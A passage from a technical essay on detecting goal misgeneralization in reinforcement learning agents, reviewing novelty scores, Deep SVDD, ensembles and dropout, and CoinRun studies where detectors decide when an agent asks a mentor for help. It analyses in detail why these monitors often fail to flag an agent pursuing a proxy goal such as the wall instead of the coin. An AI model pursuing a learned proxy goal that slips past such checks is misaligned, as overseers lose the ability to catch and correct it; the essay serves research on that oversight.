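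The evidence is mixed on whether using the covariance helps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scores using it outperformed Euclidean distance on the Atari games. Li and colleagues found the opposite in an image classifier. They fitted a normal distribution to the features of each class, then gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean one. The fit to familiar data got worse, but the detection of novel images improved steadily.

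**Nearest-neighbor distance** scores a new state by the distance from f(s) to the closest stored activation from familiar steps, or to the k-th closest so that one stray record has less influence. It does not assume that the activations have any particular shape. Suppose the familiar activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 5. A point at the center coincides with their mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0, although it is 5 units from any stored activation. A point just outside the circle, 5.1 units from the center, has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 but a neighbor only about 0.1 away. Nearest-neighbor distance ranks the center as the more novel point, which is sensible here, while Mahalanobis distance ranks it as the less novel one. If the activations don't encode the coin, however, nearest-neighbor distance can't detect that the coin has moved, because the nearest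 neighbor of a frame with a displaced coin is an ordinary frame from the middle of a level.

**Deep SVDD** (support vector data description), which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a separate network for the purpose. This network, φ, maps each familiar input to a point, and training moves these points as close as possible to a fixed center c. For n familiar inputs x_i and network weights W, the basic version minimizes

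(1/n) Σ_i ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) ‖W‖²

The second term, with a small constant λ, keeps the weights from growing large. After training, the score of a new input is ‖φ(x; W) − c‖², its squared distance from the center. A network that mapped every input to c would make the first term zero and the score useless. Ruff and colleagues therefore fix c before training and leave out each layer's constant terms, which would make this solution easy to learn.

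In a toy case, such a network detects changes in a feature that was constant in training but not in one that varied. Let each input have two features: p, which was always 1 in training, and q, which varied around 0. Let the network's output be u·p + v·q, with the center at 1 and the penalty on the weights ignored. Training then sets u to 1 and v to 0. A new input with p = 0.5 gets a score of (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, while a change in q alone, however large, leaves the score at 0.

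Deep SVDD is a reasonable candidate for detecting a coin that has moved away from its wall, and Trinh and Plaut expected it to give higher scores to frames with such coins. They trained one version on raw images and another on the agent's activations, but the activation-based version's requests for help in CoinRun did not correlate with the coin's appearance.

### What each family can register

The logits are a fixed linear function of the penultimate activations, which limits what an action score can add. Two frames with the same activations also have the same logits, so both families of scores treat them identically. But with 512 activations and ten actions, at most ten independent directions of change can affect the logits. A change in any of the other 502 or more directions can raise a latent score without changing the action probabilities.

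A latent score can thus respond to a displaced coin that has no effect on behavior, provided the penultimate layer retains some information about the coin. But the score measures any departure from the usual activations, and most of the changes it can respond to are irrelevant to the goal. New wallpaper may cause a larger departure than a moved coin. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh and colleagues found that action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of 19 environments, so the richer input often gave no advantage.

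Since the penultimate layer limits both families, a detector might instead use a representation that does not come from the policy. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) computes the Mahalanobis distance in a representation learned from a physical system's observations, and uses it to switch from the trained agent to another controller. Such a representation might encode a coin that the policy's representation omits, but it would be just as likely to encode the wallpaper.

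Combining the two families does not reliably help either. Li and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis score to a normalized maximum probability. For some networks, the sum recognized pictures of textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on two other sets of novel images.

### Classifiers that learned the background

The effect of a learned proxy on these scores is easier to measure in image classification, where experimenters can control how often the proxy matches the correct label. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, used Waterbirds, a dataset in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. They set the share of birds on the matching background to 50%, 70% or 90%. The background gives no information about the type of bird at 50%, but is a good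 proxy for it at 90%.

The trained classifiers were then tested on two kinds of novel image. "Spurious" images were landscapes of water or land with no bird, so they contained the proxy without the bird it stood for. "Non-spurious" images had neither, and included house numbers and unrelated scenes. With the energy threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the classifier trained at 50% wrongly accepted 59.9% of the empty landscapes, and the one trained at 90% accepted 74.4%. For one set of unrelated scenes, the figure rose from 19.7% to 57.4%. Each figure is an average of four training runs. The standard deviation for the empty landscapes was about 12 percentage points, so their increase is less certain than it appears from the averages alone.

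The background appears to have caused the errors. On average, the classifiers labeled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. Ming and colleagues found the same pattern in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. They trained a classifier to recognize grey hair using a training set in which most grey-haired people were men, and it labeled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

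They also compared several scores on classifiers trained with a strong correlation (70% for Waterbirds, about 80% for CelebA). The table gives the percentage of novel images that each score wrongly accepted as familiar, so lower is better.

| Score | Empty landscapes (Waterbirds) | Unrelated images (Waterbirds) | Bald men (CelebA) | Unrelated images (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 74.7 | 47.5 | 83.7 | 22.6 |
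| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 | 71.3 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4 | 0.8 | 78.8 | 2.3 |

The Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the unrelated images but accepted most of those containing the proxy. This failure is not universal, since in a third task, with colored digits, a score based on correlations between activations accepted only 4.3% of the spurious images.

Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be highly confident about an image that has none of the features defining its classes. In their model, with two equally common classes, the classifier gives one class a probability of σ(2βt) for such an image. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability, t is the strength of the background cue, and β is a positive constant that sets how heavily the classifier relies on that cue. With β = 1, a cue of t = 2.3 gives 99% confidence. The theorem shows only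 that such inputs exist, which is unsurprising when t can be arbitrarily large. The experiments are better evidence that such inputs are common.

A Waterbirds landscape with no bird resembles the stall in CoinRun, where there is a wall but no coin. At the divergence point, the agent can still go for either the wall or the coin. The closest counterpart in Waterbirds is a waterbird on land, which Ming and colleagues count as in-distribution because some appeared in training. Their experiments show that novelty scores can fail to flag an input that contains only the proxy, but do not show whether scores rise when the proxy and the intended target conflict.

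In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to eleven existing scores and five datasets with spurious novel images. The average AUROC was 0.62 for maximum probability, 0.61 for energy, 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.80 for nearest-neighbor distance. On a dataset of city and country cars, the AUROC for maximum probability was 0.385, which means the classifier tended to be more confident about backgrounds without a car than about cars. The advantage of distances shrank or reversed when there were many classes. With a hundred classes, the AUROC was 0.83 for maximum probability and 0.58 for the Mahalanobis distance.

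Zohrabi and colleagues isolated the effect of softmax by scoring images in two ways, with their distances to the class averages and with the softmax probabilities derived from those same distances. The probabilities did substantially worse, especially with two classes. For example, if a novel image lies 100 units from one class average and 105 from the other, softmax of the negative distances gives the nearer class a probability of 0.993, although the image is far from both.

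Most of these results come from a network pretrained on a broad range of photographs. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained it further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, and the distance scores suffered most. This bodes ill for an agent trained from scratch on a single game, whose activations never had to represent anything the game did not reward. (That is an inference from classifiers, not a measurement on agents.)

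Their own method, with an average AUROC of 0.85, looks for exceptions to the proxy in the training data. It splits the images in each class into those closest to their own class average and those closer to another class's average, assuming the second group has the other class's background. It then averages each group and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest average. The method needs some training images in which the proxy doesn't match the label, and the original CoinRun training set had none.

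## Why ensembles and dropout can agree on the wrong goal

With a single agent that has learned to run to the wall, a detector has no other agent's choices to compare. It could compare the choices of several agents trained separately on the same levels. Suppose that four of five agents have learned to seek the wall and the fifth has learned to seek the coin. On ordinary levels all five run right, because doing so serves both goals. Under a ledge with a coin on it, the fifth agent jumps while the others keep running, so a detector that looks for disagreement would raise an alarm where the goals diverge. But if all five agents have learned to seek the wall, they all keep running and the detector finds no disagreement.

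### How spread becomes a score

An ensemble usually consists of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights. To score an input, the detector gives it to all K networks and computes the variance of their predictions ŷ_1, …, ŷ_K:

variance = (1/K) Σ_k ŷ_k² − ((1/K) Σ_k ŷ_k)²

If five networks estimate the value of a state at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the score is the mean of the squares (102) minus the square of the mean (100), which is 2. If all five estimate it at 10, the score is 0, even if the true value is 3. The formula does not include the true value, so an error shared equally by every network does not raise the score.

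The predictions can also be the probabilities that several policies assign to one action. In the ledge example, the five probabilities of jumping might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16.

Monte Carlo dropout gets its spread from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at every step to stop the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and puts the results into the same formula.

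Detectors use this variance to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness that more data would not remove. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with cars on a highway. If the cars' speeds aren't recorded, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because more observations won't explain why some cars get farther than others in the same time. If speeds are recorded but every car so far drove equally fast, the uncertainty about faster cars is epistemic, because observing a few would resolve it.

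The example of the cars that all drove equally fast resembles CoinRun, where the coin is visible but its position never varies relative to the wall. A few training levels with the coin away from the wall would show which of the two matters. Because more data would resolve the doubt about the goal, that doubt is epistemic by definition. A perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would therefore rise when the coin and the wall separate, but the spread of an ensemble is only an estimate of that uncertainty.

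To keep randomness out of the estimate, each network can output both a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k². The total variance then splits in two:

total = (1/K) Σ_k σ_k² + [ (1/K) Σ_k μ_k² − ((1/K) Σ_k μ_k)² ]

The first term is the average reward variance that the networks predict, and the bracketed term measures their disagreement. Suppose a familiar state leads to a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability. Well-trained networks all predict a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so the first term is 25 and the bracketed term is 0. In an unfamiliar state, half the networks might predict 10 with zero variance and the other half 0 with zero variance. The total is again 25, but all of it comes from the bracketed term, so a detector should flag only the unfamiliar state.

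### Tests from 2019 to 2021

These scores did fairly well in early tests on reinforcement learning agents when they came from ensembles. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a 12-by-4 grid with a barrier in the middle. The agent started at a random position in the left half and had to reach a randomly placed target in the right half. It lost 1 point per step and earned 100 for reaching the target. Its network estimated the return from each action, and the variance of the estimate for the chosen action served as the score. For the test, the researchers swapped the sides, so the agent started on the right and the target was on the left.

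The experiment compared two ensembles with two forms of dropout. To save computation, each ensemble used one set of hidden layers with ten separate output layers, each trained on a random fifth of the training examples. One ensemble also added the output of a fixed random network. One form of dropout kept each unit active with a probability of 0.95, and the other learned its own rates.

Over 10,000 training episodes, the ensembles' uncertainty fell on the ordinary grid and stayed higher on the mirrored one. The dropout uncertainty was erratic and sometimes rose with training on the ordinary grid. It was higher on the mirrored grid at first, but the order later reversed, so a threshold that worked early in training would have failed later.

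The 2020 study tested intermediate changes by moving the start and the target toward each other's side one column at a time. The researchers also trained an agent to land a spacecraft on a pad in the upper left of the screen, then moved the pad step by step toward the lower right. The detector raised a flag when its uncertainty exceeded the training average by more than one standard deviation. This threshold is low enough that about 16% of familiar steps would exceed it if the scores followed a normal distribution.

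Sedlmeier and colleagues report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of novel states that get flagged). On the grid, the ensembles' F1 rose from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a large one. In the landing game, the best ensemble reached 0.903. Dropout's F1 ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 on the grid and from 0.280 to 0.484 in the landing game, with no clear relation to the size of the change. If novel and familiar states were equally numerous, flagging every state would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.667, only slightly below the ensembles' lowest score.

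In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two control tasks and corrupted the images in Pong. They kept only versions in which the trained agent failed. Besides ensembles and dropout, they tested DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units. In cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, with a pole four times as long. DropConnect's best was 0.992, with eight times the gravity, and dropout's was 0.780, with a quarter of the force.

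Each of those figures is the best of five trials, and the averages are lower and closer together. With the longer pole, the ensemble averaged 0.883 and DropConnect 0.880. In Pong, the ensemble was far ahead on blurred images, with a best score of 0.910 against 0.707 for DropConnect at the same setting, but DropConnect was slightly ahead on moderately noisy images. Dropout did best in the pendulum task, averaging 0.661 with five times the gravity and 0.684 with five times the mass, while the best version of the ensemble averaged about 0.60. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro still favor ensembles overall, partly because the ensembles' results varied less from trial to trial.

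Two groups that Sedlmeier and colleagues cite offer explanations for the weakness of dropout. Osband and colleagues point out that the random variation in ordinary dropout does not shrink as the network sees more data. Beluch and colleagues, who compared the methods on images, suggest that switching off units reduces a network's capacity and produces less diverse predictions than separate networks do. The first explanation does not cover the version that learns its own dropout rates, from which Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected better results.

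None of these tests set an intended goal against a proxy that had earned the same reward in training. Changing the gravity or adding noise makes a task harder without introducing a second goal. Moving the target comes closer, but in the 2020 training grid the target could be on any of 20 squares, so an agent that only went right would often have missed it. In the most altered landing game, the pad's horizontal coordinate, which the agent received as a number, was always outside the training range. A habit of moving right would hurt performance on the mirrored grid, but the states there were also new, so the rise in uncertainty is not evidence that the ensemble had detected a conflict of goals. The tests show that ensembles can detect unfamiliar situations in which an agent does badly. In CoinRun, however, the agent stays competent and the frame contains only familiar objects.

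### A linear example with a wall and a coin

A small calculation shows what the spread of an ensemble depends on. Let a model predict the value of a frame from two features. The wall feature x₁ is 3 when the wall is on the screen and 0 otherwise. The coin feature x₂ is 1 when the coin is on the screen and 0 otherwise. (The wall's feature is larger because a wall takes up more of the picture.) The prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. During training the wall and the coin always appear together and the correct value is 1, so the weights have to satisfy a single equation:

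3w₁ + w₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights do. With w₁ = 1/3 and w₂ = 0, only the wall has value. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, only the coin does. The training data cannot decide between them, but gradient descent still has to end somewhere. Since every example has the features 3 and 1, every step changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. From initial weights a and b, training ends at

w₁ = 0.3 + 0.1a − 0.3b
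w₂ = 0.1 − 0.3a + 0.9b

Now show the trained model a wall without a coin. It predicts 3w₁ = 0.9 + 0.3a − 0.9b. If a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average prediction across many models is 0.9, and the standard deviation is

√(0.3² + 0.9²) × s ≈ 0.95s

On average, the models assign 0.9 of the value to the wall. Their disagreement depends only on s. With s = 0.01, the spread is about 0.01, so nearly every model predicts about 0.9 and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is low. With s = 1, the spread is 0.95, and about a third of the models value the coin more than the wall. Both ensembles had the same training data and fit it equally well, so the difference in disagreement comes from how diverse the models were at the start and how much of that diversity remained after training, not from how many goals fit the data.

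A spread of 0.01 would still stand out in this example, because all the models predict exactly 1 on training frames. Real networks disagree somewhat even on new ordinary levels, so a detector's threshold has to be higher than that disagreement. With a threshold of 0.05, the ensemble with s = 0.01 would not flag the missing coin.

Making the initial weights more diverse would raise the score for the missing coin, but also for other changes. Suppose a third feature represents new wallpaper, and is 0 in all training frames and 3 in the test frame. Its weight stays at its random initial value throughout training, so the wallpaper adds a spread of 3s to the prediction. That is more than three times the spread from the missing coin, whatever the value of s. An ensemble diverse enough to detect the missing coin would therefore give a higher score to the wallpaper, which has no bearing on the goal.

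The example also contradicts a premise of the early detectors. Sedlmeier and colleagues assume that training reduces epistemic uncertainty only for the state-action pairs that the agent has encountered. Here, training reduces the spread of predictions for a wall without a coin from 3s to 0.95s. The variance falls by 90%, even though this input never occurred in training, because the input shares its largest feature with the training frames. A displaced coin creates frames like this, with familiar parts in a new arrangement.

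### What a Bayesian would conclude

An ideal Bayesian calculation multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the training data under that goal. The coin goal and the wall goal predict the training rewards equally well, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same however many levels the agent plays. If both start at 50%, the value of a wall without a coin remains equally likely to be 1 or 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the wall goal starts at 99%, the standard deviation is only about 0.1. The remaining uncertainty between the two goals therefore depends on the designers' prior, which they have to state explicitly as a probability for each goal.

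An ensemble's initial weights also act as a prior. For the linear model, the trained models are exactly random draws from the posterior under a prior that gives each weight mean 0 and standard deviation s. The small ensemble spread at s = 0.01 is therefore the correct Bayesian result for that prior. But engineers normally choose initial weights so that training runs smoothly, and the resulting prior need not reflect any belief about coins and walls.

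Sedlmeier and colleagues report a related conjecture by Osband and colleagues that the initial weights in an ordinary ensemble have to act as both a prior and a starting point for training. Sedlmeier and colleagues separated these two functions in one of their ensembles by adding a random network, which widened the gap between the ordinary and the mirrored grid. In the linear model, adding such a network has the same effect as increasing s, so it would raise the score for both a missing coin and new wallpaper.

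### Why dropout varies a single solution

Every pass of Monte Carlo dropout uses the weights of one trained network, with some units randomly dropped. If training gave the coin almost no weight, almost no pass responds to it.

In the linear model, the typical solution is w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. Suppose dropout keeps each feature with a probability of 0.95 and scales up the kept features so that the average prediction stays the same. Feature i then adds (0.05/0.95) × (wᵢxᵢ)² to the variance. The standard deviation is 0.208 with both the wall and the coin on the screen, and 0.206 with the wall alone. The score therefore falls slightly when the coin disappears, although this is the novel frame. Training with dropout would lead to somewhat different weights, but the score would still never rise, because dropping a feature that is already absent adds no variance. The standard deviation of 0.208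 on familiar frames also does not shrink with further training levels, which is the defect that Osband and colleagues describe.

Real networks apply dropout to hidden units, and some of these can become more active when there is no coin, so the score may not always fall. Dropout is limited to variations on what one network has learned, whereas an ensemble can include a network that has learned something else.

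### Why networks often settle on the same feature

In the linear example, the wall gets most of the value because its feature is larger. Deep networks have similar biases that changing the random seed does not easily alter. The best-studied is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple solutions.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate two classes using that feature alone. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, one feature separates the classes perfectly with a single cut, while each of the other 49 needs four. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them between examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but didn't change when they shuffled all 49 others.

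Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on pictures that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. A zero above a truck would make the two cues conflict, much like a coin placed away from its wall. The researchers found that networks stay highly confident when complex features contradict the simple one, and that combining independently trained networks did not fix this. An ensemble of such networks would classify the zero above the truck as a car, with little disagreement.

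The networks relied on the simple feature even in a noisy version of the dataset, where it could give at most 95% accuracy while the other features still allowed 100%. Reliance on the proxy was easier to reduce in CoinRun, where moving the coin in just 2% of training levels weakened it sharply. Another game from Langosco and colleagues fell somewhere between these two cases. The agent, a mouse, learned to run to the upper right corner of a maze, where the cheese always was. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

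Shah, Tamuly and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold beyond their own datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extend these findings slightly in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They prove a version of the result for small networks and show that models trained on real photographs, including the Waterbirds images, depend on only a few directions in the input. To get models that differed, they had to train each new model on features that the earlier ones had not used.

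*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides direct evidence about the goals of reinforcement learning agents. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of which matched its goal only in part or not at all, and recorded which object it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes each.

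Brown and Young fitted a single rule with 57 parameters to all the agents. Using only an agent's training history, the rule predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, excluding near-ties. The figure was 79.03% when they also excluded episodes in which an agent reached neither object, which makes for a purer test of preference. A single rule would predict these choices poorly if chance in training decided which feature an agent came to pursue. Preferences usually depended more on shape than on color. A cross was the strongest feature, and black, the color of the maze walls, was the weakest.

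The rule works like the linear example with more features. Each feature has a strength, and training on an object raises the value of its features in proportion to their strengths until the object as a whole is valuable enough. With strengths of 9 and 1, the squares of the two feature sizes in the linear example, the wall again gets nine-tenths of the value and the coin one-tenth. The following shares are calculated here from the strengths that Brown and Young fitted, starting from neutral values. An agent trained on a red cross gives about 67% of the value to the cross shape and 33% to the color red. An agent trained on a red diamond gives red the larger share, about 56%, which agrees with the strong preference for red objects in Brown and Young's agent trained on a red diamond.

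Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so they never compared two agents with identical training, which is an important weakness in the study as evidence about ensembles. Their results still limit how large the effect of the seed could be. The rule's average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. Fitting each agent's feature values separately, with 2,980 numbers instead of 57, only reduced the error to 0.125. The shared rule therefore achieves about 89% of the improvement over guessing that is possible with this type of model, and differences between individual agents, including those due to the seed, must mostly fall within the remaining 11%. All the agents had the same architecture and training algorithm, as the members of an ordinary ensemble do.

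Brown and Young also found that agents kept pursuing features of their first goal after further training on a second. This matters to designers who save computation by building an ensemble from fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network. The copies would all start with the same values (in the linear example, an s close to zero), and fine-tuning might not make them differ.

### When the random seed changes the goal

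Separately trained networks don't always learn the same thing, so the case against ensembles is incomplete. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Models that performed equally well on ordinary tests behaved differently on stress tests, sometimes only because of the random seed. The researchers emphasize that the stress tests made the models vary and did not just make all of them worse. They attribute this to underspecification, where the training data and ordinary tests leave several solutions equally acceptable. CoinRun is underspecified in this sense, which guarantees that a coin-seeking solution exists, but an ensemble benefits only if training sometimes finds it.

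Agents trained on the same task can mostly agree on the wrong goal in one test and split in another. In the first experiment of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents, differing only in random seed, to reach a yellow line in a simplified maze. When the agents then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem. If a designer had meant "reach the line", an ensemble of these agents would mostly have agreed on the wrong object. When the choice was between a green line and the yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, so an ensemble would have been split.

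This happens because an image stores yellow as a mixture of its red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line through either. Apparently, agents that used the green channel went for the green line, and those that used the red channel went for the gem. On plain black backgrounds, where neither channel had much of an advantage, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. This explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between the red and green lines explained only about 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

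In work on simplicity bias, independently trained networks differed when all the features were equally simple. An ensemble is therefore most useful when the intended goal and the proxy are about equally easy to learn. The two goals don't seem to be equally easy to learn in CoinRun, since Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several random seeds.

How easy a feature is to learn can depend on details that have little to do with the task. In the original version of the yellow-line maze, Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the gem over the red line 89% of the time. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce the result, they found that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made the line vanish about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. Ensemble members normally receive images at the same resolution, so they would all share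 any bias this causes.

An ensemble misses a minority goal when none of its networks learn it. If a fraction q of trained networks learn the proxy, all K networks in an ensemble learn it with probability q^K. For five networks, that probability is about 3% when q = 0.5, 59% when q = 0.9, and 95% when q = 0.99. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. If that is the true rate, an ensemble of five would include such an agent about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of including one would require roughly 1,500 networks.

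A single agent can also contain two different proxies. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent's actor had learned to move right, while its critic, the part that estimates future reward, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. On 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and continued right.

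Training on the same levels with the same reward can therefore produce an actor and a critic with different goals. Comparing the two may take less compute than training an ensemble, but it can miss the error because neither learned to value the coin. When the coin sits on a ledge halfway along a level, moving right and moving toward the wall require the same action, so the actor and critic agree. They conflict only once the agent has reached the wall, with the coin already behind it.

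## When detectors asked for help in CoinRun

Two studies have used such scores to decide when an agent asks a mentor for help, and measured what happens when the coin moves. Trinh and Plaut ran one in 2024. The other, *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From an Expert* by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), doesn't seem to have a public version. Plaut's research agenda lists it as under submission and available on request, but Plaut's list of publications doesn't include it. The agenda summarizes the study's CoinRun results but gives none for the maze game that the study also covers.

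Asking for help is a remedy for cases that training can't fix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once designers have identified levels that separate the two goals, they can train an agent on them. They write that if no such level is accessible before deployment, designers may need other assumptions, and they cite the example of Trinh and Plaut, who assume that someone who knows the intended goal is on call during deployment.

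### One action per request

Trinh and Plaut trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. They used the same algorithm to train a second agent, the mentor, on levels where the coin's position is random. The mentor stands in for a person who knows what to do. Real designers wouldn't have such a mentor, since anyone who could train it could train the first agent on those levels too.

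They then let the first agent play 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A detector computed a score at every time step. If the score crossed the threshold, the mentor's action replaced the agent's for that step only.

Asking for help takes up a mentor's time, and how much that matters compared with a mistake depends on the application. Trinh and Plaut therefore left requests for help out of the reward and counted them separately. Their ask-for-help percentage (AFHP) is the share of time steps on which the agent asks. They varied each detector's threshold to get a curve of average return against AFHP. One detector is better than another if the agent using it earns a higher average return at the same AFHP.

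They tested their five action scores and both versions of Deep SVDD at a range of percentile thresholds. For instance, with maximum probability and the 20th percentile, the agent asks for help whenever its highest action probability is lower than on 80% of ordinary time steps.

Trinh and Plaut report that, for the action scores, a threshold at the pth percentile led to an AFHP very close to p% on the test levels. They present this as a fact about the thresholds, but it is also evidence about detection. On ordinary levels the agent would ask on p% of steps by construction, and it would have asked more often on the test levels if moving the coin had made the scores unusual on a large share of steps. If the match were exact at every percentile, the scores would have the same distribution on both kinds of level, and a detector using them to tell test steps from ordinary ones would have an AUROC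 of 0.5. This is an inference, and the mentor's actions influenced which frames the agent saw. The scores could still have risen on the few frames that matter, because a short burst of requests would hardly change the AFHP.

### Requests at the wall

Trinh and Plaut examined the agent's runs to find out when it asked for help. With the action scores, it most often asked when it stalled at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the displaced coin.

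One interpretation they offer is that the agent realizes there is no coin and that the level is not ending with the expected reward. That is hard to reconcile with their later suggestion that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all. A simpler possibility is that the agent's action probabilities at a bare wall don't strongly favor any action merely because it never had to choose one there in training, so training never shaped them.

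Help at the wall is also of little use when each request brings only one action. Suppose the agent always moves right, the mentor always moves left toward the coin, and both move at the same speed. If the agent asks on a share a of the steps, their average progress to the left per step is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

With a = 0.1 this is −0.8, so the character stays pinned to the wall. It gets back to the coin only if the agent asks on more than half the steps. At 75%, a walk of 100 steps takes 200. Even that may be optimistic, because the character returns to familiar scenery as it leaves the wall. The agent may then become confident again, stop asking and run right. (The sum ignores jumps and obstacles, and is only meant to show the size of the problem.)

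Yet every detector improved on the agent playing alone, and the action scores did so even when the agent asked for help very rarely. Trinh and Plaut conclude that asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced their paper, it answered the question of whether asking for help works with "mostly yes", but noted "substantial weaknesses" in the current methods.

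Beating the unaided agent doesn't show that a detector times its requests well, though. The detector must also beat requests made at random times, because the mentor plays these levels better than the agent and its actions can raise the return whenever they occur. For example, the mentor might save the character from an enemy, which has nothing to do with the choice between coin and wall. Some displaced coins also lie so close to the wall that a few steps by the mentor may be enough to reach them.

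### Requests at random steps

Trinh and Plaut made that comparison with a baseline that asks for help with the same probability at every time step. This baseline significantly outperformed the action scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

They suspect that random requests do well because many of them come early. Suppose, for example, that the coin is on a ledge and a jump on any of five consecutive steps would reach it. An agent that asks for help on a random 10% of steps has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of asking at least once in that window. An agent that makes the same number of requests, but only at the wall, gets no help in that window.

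The activation-based version of Deep SVDD did clearly better than the image-based version, which barely outperformed the action scores. Trinh and Plaut suggest that this may be because a coin takes up so few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. The activation-based version also spread its requests for help through the level, and Trinh and Plaut found no correlation between those requests and the coin's appearance, so it probably did well for the same reason as the random baseline.

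The measurements are too coarse to settle close comparisons. Each level earns either 10 points or none. If the agent collects the coin in 85% of 1,000 levels, the standard error of its average return is

10 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.11

Two detectors tested on separate sets of levels would have to differ by about 0.3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A smaller difference could be enough if both were tested on the same levels. The 1,000 seeds are for levels, and Trinh and Plaut describe training one agent and one mentor, so their results don't show how much the timing of requests would vary between trained agents.

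The asking rate matters too, because few designers would want a detector that has the mentor play half the game, as happens at an AFHP of 50%. Trinh and Plaut suggest the area under the curve of return against AFHP as a general measure, but it weights high asking rates as much as the low ones that would be practical in deployment.

Even a low rate would be awkward for a human mentor. In a level of 200 steps, an AFHP of 10% means 20 separate requests, each for a single action in the middle of a run or a jump. Trinh and Plaut list longer periods of help as future work, partly to reduce the overhead of switching back and forth.

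### Handing over the rest of the level

At the other extreme, Czempin and colleagues let the agent's first request transfer control to the mentor until the level ends. Plaut explains that their main concern is high-stakes use, in which serious doubt should be enough to put the mentor in charge. Other arrangements fall between the two extremes. For example, Danesh and colleagues let control pass in either direction at every step, so the agent also has to decide when to take it back.

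The tests included maximum probability, maximum logit, both versions of Deep SVDD, an ensemble, and two rules that ignore the screen. One rule, which Plaut calls Random, decides at the start of each level whether to ask for help, with probability p of asking. The other, Heuristic, asks with a fixed probability q at every time step until the mentor takes over.

Maximum probability and Heuristic did best. The ensemble and Deep SVDD did not beat Random. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

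Random is a useful standard here because its expected return lies on a straight line between that of the agent alone, R_agent, and that of the mentor alone, R_mentor:

R(p) = R_agent + p × (R_mentor − R_agent)

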